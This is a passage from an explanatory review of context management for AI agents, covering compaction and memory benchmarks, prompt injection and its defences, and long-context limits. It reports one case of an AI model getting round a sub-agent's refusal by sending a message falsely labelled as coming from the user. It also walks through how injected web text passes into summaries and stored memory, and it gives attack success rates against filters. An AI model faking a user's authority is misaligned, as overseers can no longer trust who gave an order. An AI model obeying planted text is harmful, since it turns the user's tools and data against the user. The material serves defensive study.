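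The test puts clearing and compaction at a disadvantage. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, both strategies started only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, but runs without context management averaged 101,000 tokens for Gemini and 141,000 for GPT-5.2, so the strategies probably never took effect in many runs. DeepSeek's threshold was 100,000 tokens. Its runs with compaction grew to an average of 1.5 million tokens and had two more successes.

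Two versions of the same strategy can also score very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49.3% with Anthropic's own system for calling tools from code, nine points more than with the researchers' version. In Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, the model scored 26.7%, less than with no context management. It started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in a context already full of failed attempts.

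### Later results on LOCA-bench

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, repeated the 128,000-token test with Gemini 3 Flash. Without context management, the model solved 17 of the 75 tasks, one more than Zeng and colleagues had found, so the baseline is reproducible. It solved 32 with Claude Code's harness and 38 with VISTA, the researchers' own system.

VISTA divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the model a dashboard with each block's size and age, along with the space left in the context. The model can move blocks to an archive, leaving a short note in their place, and later read the exact text back from a file. If the context exceeds its limit, the harness disables all other tools until the model has made room. Removing the dashboard lowered scores even when the archive remained.

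Xu and colleagues also prove that some way of recovering old text is necessary. Suppose the history consists of N blocks of k random bits each, the context can hold B bits, and the agent will have to reproduce one block exactly without knowing in advance which one. A method that can't recover deleted text succeeds with a probability of at most

B/(Nk) + 1/k.

If the context holds a tenth of the history and each block has 1,000 random bits, an agent that relies on a summary can succeed at most 10.1% of the time. An agent with an archive can always succeed, as long as its instructions, the notes and one recovered block fit in the context. Real histories are more predictable than random bits, so a summary does better than this bound suggests. The comparison also assumes that the agent realises it needs the block, but the agents in Woolford and Suzuki's study often did not.

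Two other systems also made gains at 256,000 tokens, according to their own developers. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running record of the current state of the world and the requirements it has yet to meet. Across three models, it completed 8 to 12 more tasks than the strongest rival, a lead of 10.7 to 16 points. Scroll reached 86.7% with Qwen3.8-Max, 37.4 points above the best published agent. No model in the original study had exceeded 21.3% at that size. Because Scroll was compared with published scores, it's unclear how much of its lead comes from the newer model.

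### Why long searches fail

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, looked at how agents end their work as well as how often they succeed. They ran open models on three tests of finding obscure facts, BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch, five times each, with at most 100 turns per attempt. They sorted the endings into four types:

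- Give-up: the agent states that it can't solve the problem.
- Uncertain answer: the agent answers, but its reasoning admits that some conditions are unverified.
- Confident answer: the agent believes its answer meets every condition.
- No answer: the agent runs out of turns or context.

A model sorted the attempts and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

The researchers count both giving up and giving a wrong, uncertain answer as inconclusive search failures. Without context management, 53% of Qwen3.5's attempts on BrowseComp and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended this way, long before the context window was full. These failures were also common among failed attempts at questions that the same model usually answered correctly. Agents were more likely to fail this way when their history contained more unsuccessful steps, even among attempts of similar length. Telling the agent to keep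 searching barely helped, lowering GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

The researchers then tested seven ways of shortening the context. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No management | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary when the context reaches a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summary when the agent seems stuck | 59.3% | 60.3% |
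| Delete all tool results but the last at a set length | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Delete tool results older than three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| The same, plus a summary at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents, based on Context-Folding | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Both models did better with any of the methods than with none. Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7's scores with the other six methods were within 2.2 points of each other, too close to rank.

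Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models that are strong at agent work. They measure strength by a model's score without context management, and on that measure Qwen3.5 leads GLM-4.7 by only 2.6 points. The newer GLM-5.0 fits the pattern, scoring 44.6% on BrowseComp with no management, 54.2% with deletion plus summaries, and 60.0% with sub-agents. Three models are still limited evidence for the rule.

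### More searching, or better contexts?

Agents with managed contexts searched far more. These are the BrowseComp results for each model's best method in the previous table:

| | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, no management | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5, sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |
| GLM-4.7, no management | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 28 |
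| GLM-4.7, summary at a set length | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 63 |

For GLM-4.7, inconclusive failures fell by 57 points, but correct answers rose by only 15. Most of the difference was an increase in attempts that ended without an answer, typically at the 100-turn limit. Xia and colleagues therefore see context management as a way to make the agent search more. A shorter context holds fewer traces of failure, so the agent keeps searching instead of giving up.

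Extra searching does not always help. When Qwen3.5's summaries started at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, tool calls on BrowseComp rose from 42 to 58, but accuracy went from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference small enough to be noise. The share of attempts without an answer rose from 16% to 38%. An agent that admits failure after 20 searches may be better for a user than one that runs for 100 turns and returns nothing.

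If the methods help mostly by allowing more searching, a developer could instead spend the money on several independent attempts without context management. Xia and colleagues ran eight attempts and took the most common answer. This averaged 64.9% for Qwen3.5, the same as a single attempt with sub-agents, and 64.0% for GLM-4.7. The averages rose to 69.4% and 66.6% when the vote excluded attempts in which the model gave up or gave an uncertain answer.

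On BrowseComp, however, Qwen3.5 would make about 174 tool calls in eight plain attempts and 57 in one attempt with sub-agents. The researchers therefore also compared accuracy at equal numbers of tool calls, giving the managed agents several attempts too. The best context method was more accurate than plain attempts on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, plain attempts matched or beat it.

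Counting tool calls leaves out the computation needed to reread a long context, which is greater for unmanaged agents. The filter needs the agent's reasoning, which commercial providers usually encrypt, so the study covers only open models.

### Can a score for the context predict behaviour?

Running every strategy on every task is expensive, so it would be useful to score a context before the agent starts work. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, proposes a score with seven criteria. Several model "jurors" rate the context from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the overall score is the average. The last column shows each rating's correlation with the behaviour it should predict, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

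| Criterion | What the jurors look for | Behaviour it should predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | enough evidence for the agent's claims | not inventing facts | 0.63 |
| Guardrails | rules on refusing and escalating | resisting manipulation | 0.60 |
| Consistency | no conflicting instructions | following instructions | 0.57 |
| Injection hardening | outside text kept apart from trusted instructions | safety | 0.48 |
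| Tool definitions | clear names, arguments and side effects | using tools correctly | 0.47 |
| Role clarity | an explicit role and goals | completing the task | 0.40 |
| Token efficiency | no wasted text | no single behaviour | not given |

Bousetouane wrote three grades of context for agents in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, and ran them on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The poor grade had a vague role, weak tool descriptions and little evidence. The structured grade fixed these faults, and the hardened grade added refusal rules, confirmation steps and protection against outside text. The study included 300 conversations of 25 turns each.

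| | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context score (0–10) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Behaviour score (0–10) | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

The context score separates a bad context from a decent one but ranks the two decent ones in the wrong order, although the differences in behaviour are small. Bousetouane attributes the drop to hardening, which makes agents more cautious.

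The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The poor context was worse on all seven criteria at once, so almost any rating would correlate with almost any behaviour. To show that grounding prevents invented facts, Bousetouane would have to vary grounding alone, or show that it predicts invented facts better than other criteria, such as role clarity, do. Three context grades in three fields also make only nine combinations, and running more conversations doesn't add to them.

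Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the scoring software, and the software's jurors rate both the context and the behaviour. The study keeps the context score out of the behaviour score, but the jurors may still favour well-organised text in both ratings. In a further test on written documents, the jurors gave the document produced from the poor context 2 out of 10 for avoiding invented facts, while the software's detector found no unsupported claims in it. The score can serve as a checklist for finding gaps, but showing that it predicts behaviour elsewhere would require testing it on contexts that other people wrote for real agents, with outcomes that a program can check.

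### Anthropic's own comparisons

Anthropic's developer guide *Context engineering: memory, compaction, and tool clearing*, by Isabella He (2026), runs the company's three tools on one task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads and compares eight invented reviews, each about 41,000 tokens long, of animals and other organisms used in ageing research.

| | Model calls | Largest context | Final context |
|---|---|---|---|
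| No management | 5 | 335,279 tokens | 335,279 tokens |
| Compaction | 7 | 169,164 tokens | 5,829 tokens |
| Clearing | 7 | 173,137 tokens | 173,137 tokens |

Memory solves a different problem, so He tested it on a follow-up session. The notes from the first session covered four of the eight reviews, so the agent read only the other four. Without notes, it read all eight.

These are single runs, and they measure the size of the context, not the quality of the comparison the agent wrote. The only content check was on the compaction summary, which kept all three headline facts tested, such as a worm's median lifespan, but none of the three figures tested from the appendices. The agent then finished the job without reopening any file. He's advice is to identify the problem first, then use clearing for tool results that the agent can fetch again, compaction for long dialogue and reasoning, and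 memory for work that spans sessions.

Anthropic's most quoted figures come from *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which introduced clearing and the memory tool alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an internal test of search tasks, clearing alone improved performance by 29%, and clearing with memory improved it by 39%. In a web search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84%. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the underlying scores.

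Independent results suggest that a 29% gain is plausible for search. In Xia and colleagues' BrowseComp tests, the two methods that only delete tool results raised accuracy by 24% to 36% in relative terms, for example from 35.0% to 43.8%. The relative gain was 3% to 13% on LOCA-bench, where agents also fill in spreadsheets and edit databases, but the tasks often didn't trigger clearing.

### What holds across models

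Calling tools from code helped all four models on LOCA-bench and all three in Rai's experiment. Shortening the history helped every model that Xia and colleagues tested on long searches. These gains depend on how much text a task needs relative to the context limit.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how the context limit affects the comparison. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes the harness they used. They gave four recent models context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and compared two strategies. In one, the harness summarises the history when the context is 80% full and keeps the last ten events. In the other, the model decides when to compact and which events to replace, and can retrieve the originals. The gains from letting the model decide shrank as the limit grew. On machine-learning tasks that need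 less context, the gains appeared only at the tightest limits.

Whether a model should manage its own context depends on the model. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. Kimi K3 scored 43% on its own and 41% with the harness, but read 41% fewer tokens on its own. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less from managing its own context than GPT-6.1 Sol did. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted its context in only 4% of tasks, and did worse than with the harness until the limit was large enough for the two strategies to perform about the same. When warned that space was running out, it usually wrapped up and answered.

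How well a strategy works also depends on the task. In *Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked on four simple tasks under a limit of 32,000 tokens. Summaries lost or invented details when the model had to remember facts or keep track of a Sudoku grid. Ordinary coding tools could save information to files but couldn't remove it from the context.

The wording of the prompt can change the result. Devoto and colleagues told the models to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% instead of 84% when the limit was 128,000 tokens. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek also scored about eight points lower without the instruction than they did with the harness's automatic summaries, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change.

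## Untrusted text in the context

The comparisons so far assume that nobody wrote the text in the context to mislead the agent. An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared documents can't rely on that. In a prompt injection, outside text enters the context and the model treats it as an instruction. The author of that text can then direct how the agent uses the tools and data the user gave it.

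### One stream of tokens

A harness tracks where each piece of the context came from, but the model receives all the pieces joined into one sequence. The markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results are tokens too, and they work only as well as developers have trained the model to follow them. A database can accept a command and a customer's data through separate channels so that it never runs the data as a command, but nothing in a language model enforces such a separation. Putting delimiters around a web page makes the model more likely to treat the page as material to read rather than as instructions to follow, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

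Prompt injection differs from an honest error in a source. If a shop's page lists an old price, the agent gives a wrong answer but still does the task it was given, and a newer source fixes the problem. Injection also differs from misuse, in which the user asks for something the developer forbids. In an injection, the user's request is innocent and the user is usually the victim. A lie planted to mislead the agent is a borderline case because it contains no instruction, so a defence based on detecting instructions will miss it.

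How far a harness should trust a text depends on who could have written it:

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | the agent's developer |
| Tool definitions and skill files | whoever published the tool or skill |
| Project instruction file | anyone whose changes the project accepts |
| User's message | the user, and the author of anything the user pastes in |
| Tool result | often anyone, such as the sender of an email |
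| Summary or stored memory | the model, drawing on all of the above |

The same email can arrive in two of these positions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that when an agent fetches an email, the API marks it as a tool result. When the user pastes it into the chat, the model has to work out from the words alone where the request ends and the email begins. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters found no figure for how much more likely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to mark pasted text in user messages, though the model still has to treat the marked text correctly.

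Labels can also be false. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a sub-agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another sub-agent with a message labeled as coming from the user, who had written only "post". The second sub-agent could not tell from the message alone who had written it, but a separate check on tool calls blocked the command. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic saw such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored.

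### From a web page to a stored memory

Suppose the agent comparing battery suppliers opens a page with hidden text telling AI agents to rate that supplier above its competitors. The text can pass through four places:

1. Retrieved page. Before the page enters the context, the harness knows its address and can scan it or leave it out.
2. Tool result. The page enters the context with a label, and the model rereads it on every later call. If it arrives at call 10 of 50, the model reads it 41 times.
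3. Summary. The harness compacts the history, and the summary includes the line "the first supplier is the best choice". The label and the page are gone, so the line looks like the agent's own finding. Woolford and Suzuki saw agents treat false statements in summaries that way. A filter that inspects only tool results won't check the line again.
4. Memory. The agent saves the preference, and the harness loads it in later sessions about other purchases.

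Each step gives the instruction more chances to work. If the model had a 0.1% chance of obeying on each reading, and the readings were independent, 41 readings would give a 4% chance of at least one success. A memory loaded into 30 sessions of 50 calls each would be read 1,500 times, which would raise the chance to 78%. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that has ignored a text once will tend to ignore it again. A later session may also have more powerful tools than the one that read the page, such as the ability to place orders, and users find a false memory harder to trace than a bad page. If the model hasn't already repeated the page's claim elsewhere, clearing the tool result is safer than summarising it, because clearing deletes the page without rewriting it.

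*Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that got Claude Opus 4.7 to save false information to memory in 5 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 19% to 81%. In all ten, the model either noticed a possible injection or questioned whether to save the information, so its suspicion did not reliably prevent the save. Claude's system prompt forbids storing commands word for word, and Embrace The Red found that instructions were harder to plant than false facts. But a false fact such as "the user prefers this supplier" can steer later choices without being a command.

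### Training and filters

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, and the user's message priority over tool results. Training can also teach a model to compare each instruction it finds with the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Lipeng He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method of this kind called RETA. A simulated attacker writes the training examples and earns a reward for making them varied, so the model can't just memorise a few patterns.

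The researchers tested RETA against six adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text after seeing how the system responds. The attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, and none reached 10%. This kind of training lowers the success rate but doesn't guarantee an upper limit, and a new kind of attack may succeed more often than those six.

A filter is a separate program that inspects outside text before the model acts on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows why developers should test filters against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every attack in a fixed set when it protected GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

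Anthropic uses two filters. One inspects tool results as they enter the context, and the other inspects the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Code's default permission setting, auto mode, uses both. The second filter can catch an attack that the first one missed, but both are classifiers and can be wrong.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both. In the first test, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. The coding and computer-use tests used an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios, and the browser test used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

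| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | not tested |
| Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
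| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | none (auto mode) |

The Gray Swan rows give the chance of at least one success within the stated number of attempts. On that test, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

In the coding test, filters cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this setting highly permissive, because real attackers don't know their target in advance and risk detection when they try repeatedly. But a public web page gives its author an attempt on every agent that reads it. If a thousand agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, an average of one will obey.

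Scores on fixed tests also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, after 15 attempts, attacks on Gray Swan's test had a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. On Gray Swan's updated test, which includes nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, the rates rose to 4.8% and 6.5%. The article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On the newer browser test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without filters and in none with auto mode.

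The choice of test may also explain why outside readers disagree about whether protection is improving. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline. But in the Gray Swan results reported by The Decoder, Mythos 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8.

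Other researchers have also found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested, but 13% of attacks on it succeeded when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34% succeeded with the largest budget. Attackers also did better when they kept a database of strategies from earlier targets.

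In Anthropic's coding test, one safeguard weakened another. A classifier that looks for hacking requests sends suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. It sent about 64% of the requests there, and these included every successful attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those may have contained easier attacks.

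Developers also cannot assume that two layers of defence fail independently. In the same test, filters stopped 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. Attacks that get past a more resistant model may also be harder for a filter to recognise.

### Limits outside the model

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A harness can still limit what a successful attack achieves. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that reads outside text, has access to private data and can send information out, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If the harness removes the sending tools once the agent has read outside text, injected text can't make the agent use them. The attacker can still distort the agent's answer, and the restriction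 also blocks legitimate tasks such as replying to an email.

Progent takes a finer-grained approach, checking each tool call against a policy outside the agent's context. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it in three applications, with three runs of each condition. On average, 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones succeeded. In earlier research, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against defences inside the context from near zero to over 90%. The adaptive result for Progent is limited evidence, because it comes from a single hand-written type of attack on a fairly weak open model. A language model also updates Progent's policy, so an attacker could target that model too.

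| Application | Standard attacks that succeed, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 58% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent roughly halved the number of completed tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. It gave no measurable protection in the workspace application, where the standard attacks already failed without a defence. On Slack, it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 58% to 10.8%, which might justify these drawbacks for an agent that handles confidential messages. A developer therefore needs to measure the risk in each application before adopting the defence.

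### Keeping outside text away from the choice of actions

A stricter design extends calling tools from code, which already keeps tool results out of the main model's context. One model chooses the actions and another reads the outside text:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes the program.
2. When the program needs a fact from a page, it calls a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a number.
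3. The program uses that value in its next step.

The plan is written before any model reads the page, so hostile text can't add an action to it. This protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists attacks, but it covers only the sequence of actions. The page can still supply a false delivery date, and if the program takes a payment address from the page, the attacker can choose where the money goes. The harness can reduce that risk by recording where each value came from and asking the user to approve any payment to an address from an outside source.

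The design suits requests that state every step, such as "put the delivery dates from these four pages in a table", but not requests like "deal with the requests in my inbox", where the emails have to determine the actions. AutoDojo's attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request was vague. Research tasks are difficult for the same reason, since nobody can plan their steps in advance. The planning model has to see the findings to adjust its plan to them, which opens it to injection again.

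## Will larger windows and better models make context engineering unnecessary?

Most of the techniques in use exist because context windows are limited, models lose accuracy on long inputs, and reading costs money. Some developers expect all three reasons to disappear. Their argument has four premises:

1. Everything relevant to a task will fit in the window.
2. Models will use all of it equally well.
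3. Reading all of it on every call will be cheap and fast.
4. The model can make whatever choices remain.

If the first three hold, nobody has to choose what goes into the context. The fourth alone could end the developer's part in the work, because a model that selects its own context well doesn't need a large window.

Von Csefalvay (2025) made an early version of the argument in *The Snowmobile Symptom*, days after the term "context engineering" became popular. He had called prompt engineering a stopgap, and he thinks he was mostly right, since newer models infer what users want from badly written prompts. He expects context engineering to be a stopgap too. In his view, developers who gather documents, tools and requirements for a model are doing work that agents were supposed to do themselves. He recommends the practice for now but calls it "a band-aid, no more".

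But he doesn't blame the models or expect larger windows to help. He thinks agents lack shared infrastructure for discovering tools, exchanging information and checking whom to trust without a human setting up each connection. Tool search and skill files have since provided a small part of this. They still depend on someone writing descriptions that the search can match, and in *ComplexMCP* agents that searched for tools did worse than agents that had every tool loaded.

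### Will everything fit?

Breunig recalls that at the end of 2024 the advice was to put everything in the context and rely on the model to find what was relevant. GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 had one million, and Google was advertising research on windows of ten million. Meta then released Llama 4 Scout with a ten-million-token window, but it was hard to run and few people adopted it.

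Windows have barely grown since. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. These windows are large enough for many tasks. For example, the 50-call agent described earlier ended with 108,000 tokens.

But agents now take on much larger jobs. The work logs in *LongMemEval-V2* run to 115 million tokens, and Anthropic's agents wrote about two billion for their second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Replies are growing too. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one reply, which could fill another model's window. A larger window also can't supply information that nobody wrote down, such as a buyer's unstated objection to a supplier.

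### Will models use all of it equally well?

Models with windows of the same size can differ greatly in how much of the text they can use. In the MRCR v2 benchmark, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on one subject, and the model must reproduce a particular reply. The scores below are for the version with eight requests and come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the company blog CodingFleet.

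| Model | Score at or near one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% |

The results in the table partly support both sides. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4, so losses on long inputs can be reduced. But Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6, the model it replaced, so a developer who had relied on Opus 4.6 to read very long inputs would have had to test again. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, but that doesn't show how it would score at one million.

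Finding one hidden item is much easier than finding several. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 found a single item 96% of the time but scored 74% with eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 78% to 41%. Part of this drop may occur because each additional item is another chance to miss one. If a test requires all eight items, a model that independently finds each one 96% of the time finds them all only 72% of the time. A real task that depends on many facts has the same problem, even if the model reads well.

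Tests closer to office work remain hard for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. Either the difficulty of the cases or the length of the records could explain these scores.

The strongest evidence that larger windows and better models will make context engineering unnecessary is the GraphWalks "Parents" test, where Mythos 5 scored 97.5% at a million tokens. The strongest objection is that a larger window makes room for more outdated copies and competing facts, which do more harm than neutral text.

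### The Root Theorem of Context Engineering

The opposite assumption is that quality always falls as the window fills, for any model. Odriozola Schick (2026), in *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering*, treats this as an axiom, alongside the axiom that every window is finite. He writes the fidelity of a model's output after P tokens of context as

F(P) = 1 − D·P / 100,000,

where D is the share of fidelity lost per 100,000 tokens. From more than 60 of his own sessions with Claude Opus models, he estimates D at 1 to 2%. The harness should compact before F falls below a chosen target, which happens at

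P_gate = 100,000 × (1 − F_target) / D.

With D = 2% and a target of 97.5%, the gate is at 125,000 tokens. Because the model has to write the summary inside the same degraded context, he triggers compaction at half that, about 62,500 tokens. Window size does not appear in the formula, so a larger window adds room but does not delay the loss of quality.

The axioms don't imply the "theorem" that a system should maximise the ratio of signal to tokens. Suppose one context has 10 useful facts in 100 tokens and another has 60 in 1,000. The first has the higher ratio, 0.10 against 0.06, but at D = 2% the second loses only 0.02% of its fidelity, so by his own formula it delivers about six times as much signal. The axioms support a weaker rule, that a system should prefer the shortest of the contexts that contain the same information.

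Measured losses do not fit a single rate:

| Test | Points lost per 100,000 added tokens |
|---|---|
| Odriozola Schick's estimate | 1–2 |
| GraphWalks, Claude Mythos 5, 256,000 to one million tokens | 1.6 |
| GraphWalks, Claude Opus 4.8, same range | 2.4 |
| Roig, median model, 32,000 to 128,000 | 10.8 |
| Roig, GLM 4.6, 128,000 to 200,000 | 67 |

The GraphWalks figures are close to his estimate, although the problems also get harder as the network grows. The others are far above it, and GLM 4.6 collapses suddenly, which a straight line can't describe. By contrast, neutral filler barely reduced performance in Liu's tests.

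Odriozola Schick anticipates part of this. He calls the line an approximation, expects a plateau followed by a cliff, and concedes that the real curve is "not yet measured". He also lets D vary with the content, but then someone has to measure D for each kind of text before a harness can use the formula to decide when to compact.

His advice to compact early has little support either. In Salle and colleagues' tests, compacting earlier brought no measurable benefit and made one model perform worse. He also predicts that only a system that keeps rewriting its memory can last indefinitely. But VISTA limits its context by moving exact text to an archive, and Xu and colleagues proved that some details can be preserved only this way.

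The evidence for his own system is that its memory file held about 6,000 tokens after 62 sessions, while a file that only grows was projected to reach 16,000. At D = 2%, that difference amounts to 0.2 points of fidelity.

### Will reading everything be cheap?

Prices support this premise better than accuracy does. Anthropic dropped its surcharge on long inputs for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). Since then, the price of its best model has fallen from $10 per million input tokens with Fable 5.1 to $8 with Fable 5.2, and the price of rereading cached text has fallen from $0.25 to $0.20 (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

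Pricing differs at other companies. When a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of all of the request's input and cached text. Google's input price for Gemini 4 Carbon rose from $2 to $4 per million tokens when a promotion ended on 30 November.

Suppose an agent loads 800,000 tokens at the start and makes 50 calls. Leaving out what the agent adds along the way, the input costs:

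| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the text in the cache | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| Each later call | $0.16 | $0.64 |
| All 50 calls | $15.84 | $47.36 |

Fifteen dollars may be trivial for a legal review but too much for answering a customer's question about a refund. It is about nine times the $1.65 cost of the earlier agent, which started with 10,000 tokens and read more as it worked. The provider also has to process new text before the model can reply, and caching only partly removes that wait. As with loading a whole collection, the calculation depends on text staying the same from call to call.

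### Training models to manage their own context

The fourth premise has the most research behind it. Researchers train the model to manage context instead of adding a better summary prompt to the harness.

ReSum, which Alibaba researchers published in 2025, trains web-research agents to work from summaries. A run that passes through a summary has no single context to train on, so the method works as follows:

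1. The agent searches until its context is nearly full.
2. A separate model, trained for the purpose, writes a summary of the history.
3. The agent continues from the question and the summary.
4. At the end, a program scores the answer. Training cuts the run at each summary and gives every segment that same score.

The last step rewards early searches that became useful only after a summary. Summaries alone raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across three benchmarks, and training added up to 8.2 points more. Cursor trains its coding model Composer in a similar way, but Composer writes the summaries itself, so training can reward it for keeping information it will need later.

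MemAgent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in 2025, keeps the context about the same size however long the document is. The model reads the document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens, and it answers from the final memory alone. A million-token document takes 200 calls of about 7,000 input tokens each, or 1.4 million tokens, and doubling the document's length doubles that total. The researchers trained the model on texts of 32,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than 5% on questions about texts of 3.5 million tokens.

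MemAgent is given the question before it starts reading, though. Compaction in an open-ended conversation happens before later questions are known, and training can't remove the limit that Tirmazi and colleagues proved for this kind of compaction.

AgentFold, also from Alibaba in 2025, has the model update its history at every step. The model either condenses only the latest step or merges a whole finished subtask into one note, so details of current work can survive longer than those of old work. AgentFold's 30-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% on BrowseComp and ReSum's model of the same size scored 18.3%, but the two differ in training data as well as method. In SelfCompact (2026), the model chooses when to compact instead of following a fixed schedule like AgentFold's.

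Context-Folding also helped only after training. Devoto and colleagues found that some commercial models manage a tight context far better than others.

Training of this kind improves only what the score measures. If a summary drops the location of a bug, the agent fails the tests and training discourages the omission. If the summary drops the rule "don't touch the database" and the agent happens to finish without touching it, the score is the same. This may be one reason summaries lose rules more often than feature requests, although nobody has tested that explanation.

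### What developers removed and what they had to add

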